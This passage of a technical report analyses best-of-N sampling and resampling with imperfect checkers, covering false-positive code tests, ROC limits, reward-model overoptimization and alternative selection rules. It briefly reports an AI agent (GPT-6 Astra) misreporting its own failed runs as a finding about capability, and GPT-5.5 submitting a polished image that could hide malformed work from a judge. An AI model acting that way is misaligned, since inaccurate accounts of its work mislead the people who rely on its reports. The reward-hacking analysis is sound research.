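Stroebl and colleagues took 200 stored programs for each HumanEval problem, shuffled their order 1,000 times and, for each limit K, returned the first passing program among the first K. A correct program scored 1 point, returning nothing scored 0, and a wrong program lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the penalty being tested. With a penalty of 4, the best K was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best K was zero.

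The best number of attempts, K, was low for some models but not all. For Llama 3.1 70B, programs that passed on later attempts were wrong much more often than those that passed early. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose only gradually across attempts, so the best K was much higher when the penalty for a wrong program was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

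Stroebl and colleagues also describe the pattern with a model much like the two-problem example. In their model, which is based on results for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. Every correct program passes, and so do a quarter of wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, 1 or 2, the best number of attempts is three, two or one, respectively. But if the penalty is less than about 0.6, even the hard problems are worth attempting, and it is best to keep drawing until something passes. Whether the best number of attempts is finite and low therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. They acknowledge that they have no evidence about how large the penalty would be in real use.

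The false positives were also worse in ways the tests did not measure. In a separate experiment, prompts asked for a particular naming style, short lines and functions, or a comment on every line. For every model and every instruction, programs that passed only the original tests followed the instruction less often than correct programs did.

Stroebl and colleagues then read ten false positives. The faults included logical errors, mishandled unusual inputs, and code too slow for large inputs. Some of the problems were ambiguous. For example, one program failed an extended test because it raised an error when given an empty list, while the test expected it to return an empty list. Some programs counted as wrong may therefore have followed a reasonable reading of the task.

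### The ROC curve and the large-budget limit

Some checkers give a graded score, such as the number of tests passed or a model's confidence. To resample with such a score, a developer chooses a threshold and accepts any answer that reaches it. Lowering the threshold accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t, the fraction of right answers accepted, against f, the fraction of wrong answers accepted, for every possible threshold. It starts at the origin, where nothing passes, and ends at f = 1 and t = 1, where everything does. A score unrelated to correctness gives a diagonal line, and a perfect score gives a curve that reaches t = 1 while f is still 0.

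Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single question, the generator's success rate and the ROC curve completely determine how accurate resampling and best-of-N will be. Raising the threshold makes the search longer and moves it along the curve toward the origin. If the curve has slope m there, t is close to mf. Putting this into the formula for A cancels f and gives the limit

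pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Best-of-N approaches the same limit, because the winner's score keeps rising as N grows, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The slope m is the density of right answers' scores at the top of the range divided by the density of wrong answers' scores there. This ratio also determined the outcome for reward models. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts with a vertical jump and the limit is 100%.

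For a pass-or-fail test with random tie-breaking, the curve is two straight lines that meet at the test's values of f and t. The first line has slope t/f, which gives the earlier formula for A.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the accuracy of best-of-N cannot fall as N grows if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. A pass-or-fail test has a two-line curve, which is concave whenever right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Success on each problem therefore levels off with such a test, but it can fall with a reward model, whose curve may not be concave.

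At small budgets, the gain from more draws depends on the area under the whole curve, a. This is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

Two invented scorers, both used at p = 0.1, show how little we can learn from a small trial. The first is a pass-or-fail test that accepts every right answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%). The second gives its top score to 1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, a middle score to the other right answers and 3% of wrong ones, and a low score to the remaining wrong answers. Both have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.975.

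| Draws | Success, first scorer | Success, second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 55% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 10% |

The second scorer's curve has a slope of only 1 at the origin, so correct and wrong answers are equally likely to get its top score. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a scorer's success rate approaches a limit below 100%, then for any number of draws there are other scorers whose success rates are almost identical up to that point but then approach 0% or 100%.

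In these experiments, language models rated answers to grade-school and competition math questions from 0 to 10, and the score was usually the average of five ratings. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N accuracy was nearly the same with every scorer for up to three draws, then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few draws but differed with more.

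For individual questions, the formulas matched the measured accuracy very closely. Dorner and colleagues used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate the search, so the match confirms the mathematics but does not show that someone could forecast the accuracy of a large search from a separate small sample.

They also prove that when the curve is concave, resampling with a suitable threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. The advantage disappears at large budgets. Resampling is also harder to run in parallel, and the number of draws it needs for any one question is unpredictable.

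### AlphaCode's example tests

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, used incomplete tests to filter its programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) sampled up to a million programs per problem but allowed only ten submissions, which hidden tests judged. To choose the ten, they first kept the programs that passed the example tests in the problem statement, which usually had one or two such tests.

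This filter removed about 99% of the programs. With the largest model, 0.73% passed on average, or about 7,300 out of a million. At least one program passed on 92% of the validation problems, but only 32% had a correct program among the ten submissions. On about 60% of the problems, some programs passed the examples but none of those submitted was correct. A filter that rejects more than 99% of wrong programs can still let through more wrong programs than right ones when right programs are far rarer than one in a hundred.

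Li and colleagues therefore added a second step. Another model wrote new test inputs, without the correct outputs, and the system grouped programs that behaved the same way on them. It then submitted one program from each of the largest groups. This worked because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while wrong ones can fail in many ways. Grouping raised the share of problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2%. Without any filtering, drawing more programs didn't help, because the ten submissions were random picks.

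Li and colleagues also checked how often programs that passed all of a benchmark's tests were wrong. For each benchmark, they read one solution to each of 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model appeared to have solved.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong among passing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% |

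They call these percentages false positive rates, but in this report's notation the percentages estimate 1 − A, not f, so they depend on the generator and the number of programs it wrote as well as on the tests. The number of programs per problem ranged from 200 for HumanEval to a million for CodeContests.

The improvement on CodeContests came from altering existing test inputs, keeping the new ones for which 30 correct programs produced the same output, and dropping problems that still had too few tests. The final 4% false positive rate is based on only two solutions out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Another 42% of the solutions gave correct results but were too slow for the contest's limits.

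### Test errors in current benchmarks

More recent studies have found the same kind of error in the tests that SWE-bench uses to judge bug fixes. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found 36 problems whose original tests were insufficient. Of these, 23 belong to SWE-bench Lite and 26 to SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. On the Lite problems, 170 (28.4%) of the 599 fixes that had passed the original tests were wrong. On the Verified problems, 92 (15.7%) of 584 were wrong.

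These rates apply only to the affected problems, which make up about 8% of Lite and 5% of Verified, so they do not mean that a quarter of all reported successes are false. However, the method finds only the errors its own tests expose.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that fixes can be wrong even when they pass all of a project's developer tests. Of the fixes that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional, faulty changes to the program's behavior. A test written for one bug is unlikely to catch a new fault elsewhere.

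*SWE-ABS* (2026) tries to find such gaps in two stages. The first identifies the code that a fix affects and writes tests that run it. These tests must not depend on incidental details of the official fix, because they would then reject correct alternatives. The second stage creates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. In the notation above, stricter tests help only if they lower f by a larger factor than they lower t.

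A correct fix can sometimes fail the original tests, although *SWE-ABS* describes passing them as necessary for correctness. Brown and colleagues found SWE-bench tests that the official fixes sometimes failed.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares checkers of different strengths on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Some are artificial checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and others use the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, or both. The combined tests also determine which programs count as correct, so the comparison cannot reveal errors in those tests. For the artificial checkers, the formula predicts little benefit on hard problems. At p = 0.1 and t = 1, rejecting 75% of wrong programs raises accuracy only from 10% to 31%.

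### Stronger models and better tests

This limit matters less for a stronger model, which rarely needs the tests to catch its mistakes. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, accuracy with the tests in the first table rises from 17% to 95%. The limit hardly matters on problems that a current model nearly always solves. But people usually run large searches on problems where a single attempt rarely works, so p is low.

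The tests can also become less effective as the generator improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests, for 17 models on HumanEval, again using the extended tests as the truth. It rose almost in step with the models' ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right, and a few simple tests catch obvious errors better than subtle ones.

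This result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because the two concern different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 31%, and a weak one has p = 0.1 and f = 1.5%. Then 97% of the strong model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. But if both had p = 0.01 on a harder problem and kept the same f, those shares would be 3% for the strong model and 40% for the weak one.

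Nobody has shown that f would stay the same on harder problems, and both experiments stop at GPT-4o, which current models far surpass. The experiments show that an f measured with one generator may be badly wrong for the next. A developer can correct for some of this by raising the threshold if the checker gives a graded score, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to raise. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that for 16 of 19 reward models, a stronger generator's wrong math answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker generator's. When the threshold was adjusted so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, this was true for only nine.

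Better tests raise the limit, as the added CodeContests tests show. Cutting f tenfold gives roughly the same accuracy on problems with a tenth of the success rate. Lower values of f are also harder to verify. If 1,000 programs known to be wrong all fail the tests, f could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At p = 0.001, as few as 25% of passing programs could then be correct.

Asking several language models to judge an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judgment with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, which slightly lowers t/f, the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer acceptance. On GPQA, a set of difficult science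 questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%, so the extra judgments helped.

The effect of f, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, also depends on the number of draws, N. If each draw is right with probability p, the loss in success is at most N × (1 − p) × f, compared with a checker that has the same chance t of accepting a right answer but accepts no wrong ones. With f = 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point for ten draws, which few experiments would detect. At 1,000 draws, the bound is about 100 points. If p is 0.0001 and t is 1, 1,000 draws would give a right answer 9.5% of the time with an exact checker. With f = 0.1%, they would give a right answer only about 6% of the time and a wrong answer about 61% of the time.

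## Choosing how many samples to draw and how to select among them

A scorer that chooses well among ten candidates can choose badly among a thousand. A developer therefore has to decide on the number of candidates and the selection method together, and can do so in six steps.

### Step 1: State what the scorer guarantees

If Lean's kernel accepts a candidate proof, the formal statement has a valid proof. If a program passes its unit tests, it gave the expected outputs on those inputs. A high score from a reward model doesn't guarantee anything about the answer, because it only predicts that people would like it.

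If the checker tests exactly what the user wants, extra candidates can't hurt, and the only limit on the search is the compute they require. If the checker is exact but may be testing the wrong statement, as when a program has translated a theorem into Lean, someone should read the formal statement before the search begins. In all other cases, the developer needs to measure how often the candidates the scorer picks are right.

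### Step 2: Label a pilot set by a trusted method

The pilot questions should resemble those the search will be used on. For each one, the developer draws at least as many candidates as the largest search being considered and records their proxy scores. The true scores should come from a method unlikely to share the scorer's faults, such as an answer key, a much larger set of tests, or people who can't see the proxy scores.

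Labeling every candidate is often too expensive. Labels for the highest-scoring candidates are enough to estimate the true score at large N, but not to measure coverage, because a correct answer may be far down the ranking. Labeling a random sample of the other candidates as well helps estimate coverage.

The generator should not label its own work, because language models tend to prefer their own output. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

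Self-preference does less harm when all the candidates come from one generator, because adding the same bonus to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. This may partly explain why self-verification could pick out right answers among a model's own attempts. The bias matters more when the pool also contains work by people or other models, or when the model must decide whether its best answer is good enough to use.

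### Step 3: Plot coverage, proxy score and true score against N

The pooled estimator can be used to calculate every point on these curves from one set of candidates. Plotting N on a logarithmic axis makes both the early gains and any later decline visible. Comparing the three curves helps show what limits the search.

| Problem | Coverage | True score | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | Low even at large N | Close to coverage | A better generator, or splitting the task into parts |
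| Poor selection | High or rising | Flat and far below coverage | A better scorer |
| Overoptimization | High or rising | Falling while the proxy score rises | Fewer candidates, another selection rule or a better scorer |

A search can have more than one of these problems. The average success rate can stay flat even when overoptimization lowers success on some questions, because gains on other questions offset the losses. The developer can detect this by also counting the questions gained and lost.

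Coverage sometimes looks low because of a fault in the experiment. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models' capabilities. Before concluding that the generator is weak, a developer should check that the attempts finished and that the checker accepts known right answers.

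### Step 4: Find where the true score flattens or falls

A decline is easy to miss in a small pilot. In the invented example with three kinds of candidate, success falls from 94.8% at 44 candidates to 90.5% at 100. If a developer compared these budgets on 200 questions, about ten answers would change from right to wrong and about two from wrong to right. If the budgets were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 4% of the time, so 200 questions are barely enough to detect this drop.

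Choosing the best N from a pilot also makes that N look better than it is, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The developer can correct for this by choosing N on half the questions and measuring its success on the other half. Gui and colleagues similarly validated their budget rule on held-out data.

Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that calculates the turning point from labeled candidates. Let u be a candidate's rank by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let r(u) be the average true score at that rank. The rank of the best-of-N winner has density N·u^(N−1), so its expected true score is the integral of r(u)·N·u^(N−1). Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

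∫ r(u)(1 + N log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + N log u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/N), which holds for roughly the top 1/N of candidates. At N = 100, a small increase in N therefore shifts probability from lower-ranked candidates to the top 1%. At the turning point, the gain from this shift equals the loss.

HedgeTune needs true scores for a calibration sample, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting from a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model. If the source of these scores shares the proxy's faults, the calculated N will be too high. The algorithm also assumes that the curve of true score against N changes direction at most once, which is not always true. Plotting the whole curve guards against mistaking a low point or a minor peak for the best N.

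### Step 5: Set the budget from gain, cost and harm

Suppose a right answer is worth G, a wrong one does harm L, and each candidate costs c to generate and score. If the program always returns an answer and is right with probability s(N), the expected value of a search is

(G + L) × s(N) − L − cN.

Another candidate is worth drawing if it raises s by more than c/(G + L). Because each candidate costs money, the best number to draw is usually smaller than the N at which the true score peaks.

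In the invented example, suppose a right answer is worth $1 and each candidate costs one cent. If wrong answers do no harm, the best budget is 21 candidates, which gives a right answer 87.2% of the time. If a wrong answer does $9 of harm, the best budget rises to 38 candidates, which gives a right answer 94.5% of the time. The expected value is then only seven cents per question, so with a slightly worse scorer it would be better to return nothing.

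Suppose the developer could spend money either on more candidates or on a better scorer that cuts high-scoring wrong answers from one in 1,000 candidates to one in 10,000.

| N | Success, original scorer | Success, better scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| 44 | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| 66 | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90.5% |

Reducing the number of attractive wrong answers tenfold raises the best number of samples, N, only from about 44 to 66, but it raises peak success from 94.8% to 99.2%. The best N changes little because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to attractive wrong ones. The failure rate at the best N falls almost in proportion to the number of attractive wrong answers, to about a seventh of its original value.

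At ten candidates, switching to the better scorer adds less than one point, while drawing 44 candidates with the original scorer adds 30. A developer who starts with a small search should draw more candidates first. Near the peak, more candidates don't help, and further improvement requires a better scorer or a different selection rule.

With the prices above and the best N for each scorer, the better scorer is worth up to 1.7 cents per question if wrong answers are harmless and up to 35 cents if each one does $9 of harm.

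Changing the selection rule can help even more. Suppose the program keeps the original scorer but returns the first candidate that scores at least 0.8. It is right 100 times in 101 (99.0%) and draws about ten candidates on average. With $9 of harm per wrong answer, the expected value is 80 cents per question, compared with 42 cents for best-of-N with the better scorer. Best-of-N fails in this example because it prefers candidates scoring 0.9 to those scoring 0.8, even though they are less likely to be right. The developer would need labeled candidates to discover this, and real scores rarely separate good and bad answers so clearly.

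### Step 6: Recheck after changing the generator

A new generator can change the best N because it changes how often right answers appear and how convincing the wrong ones look. Suppose half of the new generator's candidates are right, up from a tenth, and attractive wrong answers remain at one in 1,000. The best N falls from 44 to nine, with a success rate of 98.9%. Keeping N at 44 would take about five times as many samples and lower success to 95.7%.

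If the new generator also produced attractive wrong answers ten times as often, success at the old N would be 64%, compared with 94.8% for the old generator. Drawing six candidates instead would raise it to 92.8%. Upgrading the generator can therefore make a search worse if the developer keeps the old N.

Any automated judge that supplies the pilot's true scores also needs to be tested again. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an agent that opens work in real applications and judges whether a client would accept it. The center calibrated this agent on earlier models but concludes that human judges are still necessary. On one design task, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model, so a judge that looked only at the picture would have overrated the work.

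### Improving the score

Combining several scorers can improve a learned score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to do this: taking the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It used a gold model as the judge and 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Best-of-N showed no overoptimization with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did overoptimize with the plain average when the training labels had 25% noise. In reinforcement learning, even the two better methods needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely.

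Taking the lowest score helps because a wrong answer then scores high only if every reward model overrates it. If two reward models each independently overrated one candidate in 1,000, both would overrate only one in a million, and peak success in the invented example would be about 99.99%. But if the two models shared half of their errors, both would overrate one candidate in 2,000, and peak success would be only 97.0%.

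*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that the reward models in real ensembles share errors. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in their final training, and both beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated errors, because every member shared some of them. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later methods reduce the computation an ensemble needs by giving one network several scoring outputs, or average the weights of several reward models to make scoring more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Scorers that share most of a network probably share more of its errors too, so ensembles that save computation this way may offer less protection.

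Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, gives more weight to verifiers that seem more accurate. It turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject and estimates how accurate the votes are, mostly without labels. Let π be the share of candidates that are right. If verifier i accepts a fraction aᵢ of right candidates and bᵢ of wrong ones, and two verifiers' errors are independent, then both accept a candidate with probability

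π·a₁·a₂ + (1 − π)·b₁·b₂.

The program can measure how often each pair of verifiers agrees, and it estimates π from labels for about 1% of the questions. With enough verifiers, it can then solve for every a and b. For example, if π = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 for both verifiers, each accepts 60% of candidates. If their votes were unrelated, 36% of candidates would be accepted by both, but the share is 45%, and the method attributes the extra agreement to accuracy.

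The weakness is that verifiers can also agree because they share errors. Two verifiers that are both biased toward long answers would often agree, and Weaver would overestimate their accuracy.

The main test used 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro |
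|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

The plain average used the top ten reward models on RewardBench, but on MATH-500 and GPQA, selecting answers with it gave worse results than taking the first answer. Weaver came much closer to coverage on all four sets and kept improving up to 1,024 candidates, while the other methods levelled off.

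These results are less certain for someone without an answer key, for two reasons. The researchers also explored fitting separate weights to groups of questions, but they grouped the questions by the proportion of right answers, which a user would not know. Weaver also had trouble on a difficult competition set where right answers were rare, which is where a large search would be most useful.

Running all 33 verifiers on 100 answers took about 35 exaFLOPs per question. A model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's combined score, reduced this to about one exaFLOP and kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. Its training and test questions came from different parts of the same data set, so its accuracy on other kinds of question is uncertain.

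### Changing the selection rule

A developer can also keep the scorer but rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. The choice of λ matters as much as the choice of N does in best-of-N. With a very large pool in the invented example, soft best-of-N picks a right answer 57% of the time at λ = 5, 95% at λ = 14 and less than 1% at λ = 100.

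Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small reward models trained on a gold model's preferences. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection reached the peak gold score and avoided the decline. In a second test, they made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Tuned soft selection scored about 10% higher than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. The first test is more informative, because a tuned rule should do well against a fault the researchers designed themselves.

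Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, draws a random number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It has only one setting to tune and nearly matches the ideal trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. But that ideal is defined by the proxy score, so approaching it doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

Soft selection helped less in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As N grew, best-of-N increasingly favored actions that were scored too highly. Soft selection from 75 candidates gave a modest improvement. No setting was best for both safety and task performance under every kind of scoring error.

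*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bound on the harm that scoring errors can do. Suppose a selection rule multiplies the probability of each output y by w(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error in the chosen answer's score is at most √(C·ε²), where C is the average of w(y)² and ε² is the average squared scoring error, both taken over outputs drawn from the generator.

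For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the bound grows with √N. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.10 at N = 8 and 1.0 at N = 800, where it no longer guarantees anything. The possible damage therefore grows with N even though the reward model's average error on the generator's outputs stays the same.

Their rule, called inference-time pessimism, limits how much more likely any output can become. It gives each candidate the weight

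w = max(0, (score − cutoff)/β),

with the cutoff set so that the average weight is 1. The program then goes through the candidates, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, so a slightly higher score brings only a slightly higher chance of selection. In soft best-of-N, the weight grows exponentially.

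Applied to the invented example with a large pool, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Best setting | Right answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 44 | 94.8% |
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 14 | 95.4% |
| Inference-time pessimism | β = 0.05 | 98.8% |
| First candidate above a threshold | 0.8 | 99.0% |

This ranking holds for one invented scorer. If another scorer's highest scores were its most reliable, a rule that largely ignored differences among those scores would waste information.

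The guarantee for pessimism depends on how well the generator covers good answers. Huang and colleagues measure this with C for an ideal rule. C is different from pass@k coverage. If the ideal rule returns only right answers, in the generator's original proportions, C is 1/p, where p is the generator's success rate. The guarantee is therefore weaker for harder questions, because p is lower.

No method can guarantee a loss below about √(C·ε²)/4, and pessimism with the right β comes within a constant factor of this limit. Best-of-N, even with the best N, can generally guarantee only a loss of about the cube root of C·ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the square root of C·ε² is about 0.03 and the cube root is 0.10. The difference mostly disappears under the stricter assumption that no good answer is far rarer in the generator's output than in the ideal rule's.

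With a fixed β, drawing more candidates cannot raise the loss above a fixed bound. Performance can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, and choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, which developers seldom do. The bounds are also conservative. In the invented example, C·ε² is about 0.86, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, even though most of the error is harmless and comes from scoring ordinary wrong answers 0.3 instead of zero.

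Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N and pessimism on three mathematics and science benchmarks, using four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator, pessimism had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The difference was clearest on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the generator alone and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model on the same questions, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%.

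The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. It shows that pessimism is safer when N is too large, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Their theory predicts little benefit from pessimism on these benchmarks, because the usually stricter assumption about rare answers is no stronger than the ordinary one when answers are either right or wrong.

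Later work also suggests that tuning N can be enough. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures quality by win rate, the chance that an answer beats a competing one, instead of average true score. By this measure, best-of-N with the right N is optimal in accuracy and computation. It still gets worse when N is too large, but the paper gives a regularized version that avoids this.

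*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the rule of Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it also rejects good answers that are slightly unusual. Its method, caution, applies the same pessimism to answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. In the paper's main comparison, performance with caution kept improving as N grew, while three best-of-N curves rose and then fell. The method depends on the reward model's worst mistakes being on unfamiliar answers, so it would not help with a familiar kind of wrong answer that the reward model scores highly.

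Gui and colleagues describe another 2026 method, Best-of-Tails, which uses how the highest scores are distributed to decide how cautious to be. It needs no labels when it runs, but the distribution of scores alone is weak evidence of whether more search will help.

Tuning N on labeled questions is the simplest of these methods, and it can correct overoptimization from any cause within the range tested. The other rules are most attractive when the best N varies widely between questions, since any fixed N would then be too large for some and too small for others. A developer should compare them against best-of-N with N tuned, on questions not used to tune either method.

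### When to search step by step

The methods above choose among finished answers. Step-by-step search discards bad beginnings early, so it can find answers that the generator would almost never write in one attempt. But it uses the scorer many times for each answer, and one scoring mistake can spoil the result.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the search selects a correct step 95% of the time, so all ten steps are correct 60% of the time. On a hard problem where the generator gets each step right 70% of the time, a single unguided attempt succeeds only 3% of the time, so the search raises the success rate from 3% to 60%. On an easy problem where the generator gets each step right 98% of the time, an unguided attempt succeeds 82% of the time, and the same search lowers the success rate to 60%.

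The 2024 results of Snell and colleagues fit this pattern. Beam search got worse with a larger budget on easier problems but beat best-of-N on problems of medium difficulty. Some beam search solutions were very short or ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, which suggests the search was exploiting the scorer. On the hardest problems, no method made much progress.

In one study, choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate the difficulty. A developer could make a rough estimate from a few initial samples and use step-by-step search only when those samples score poorly or rarely agree.

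The right method depends on more than difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy also depends heavily on the generator and the step scorer. With the best strategy for each case, a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The size of the search matters too. Yu and colleagues' guided search beat plain sampling when each produced one finished solution but lost when each produced 32.

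Step-by-step search is much safer with an exact checker such as Lean, because a misleading score can then make the search miss a proof but not accept a false one. A developer can guard against missed proofs by reserving part of the budget for independent attempts at the whole proof.
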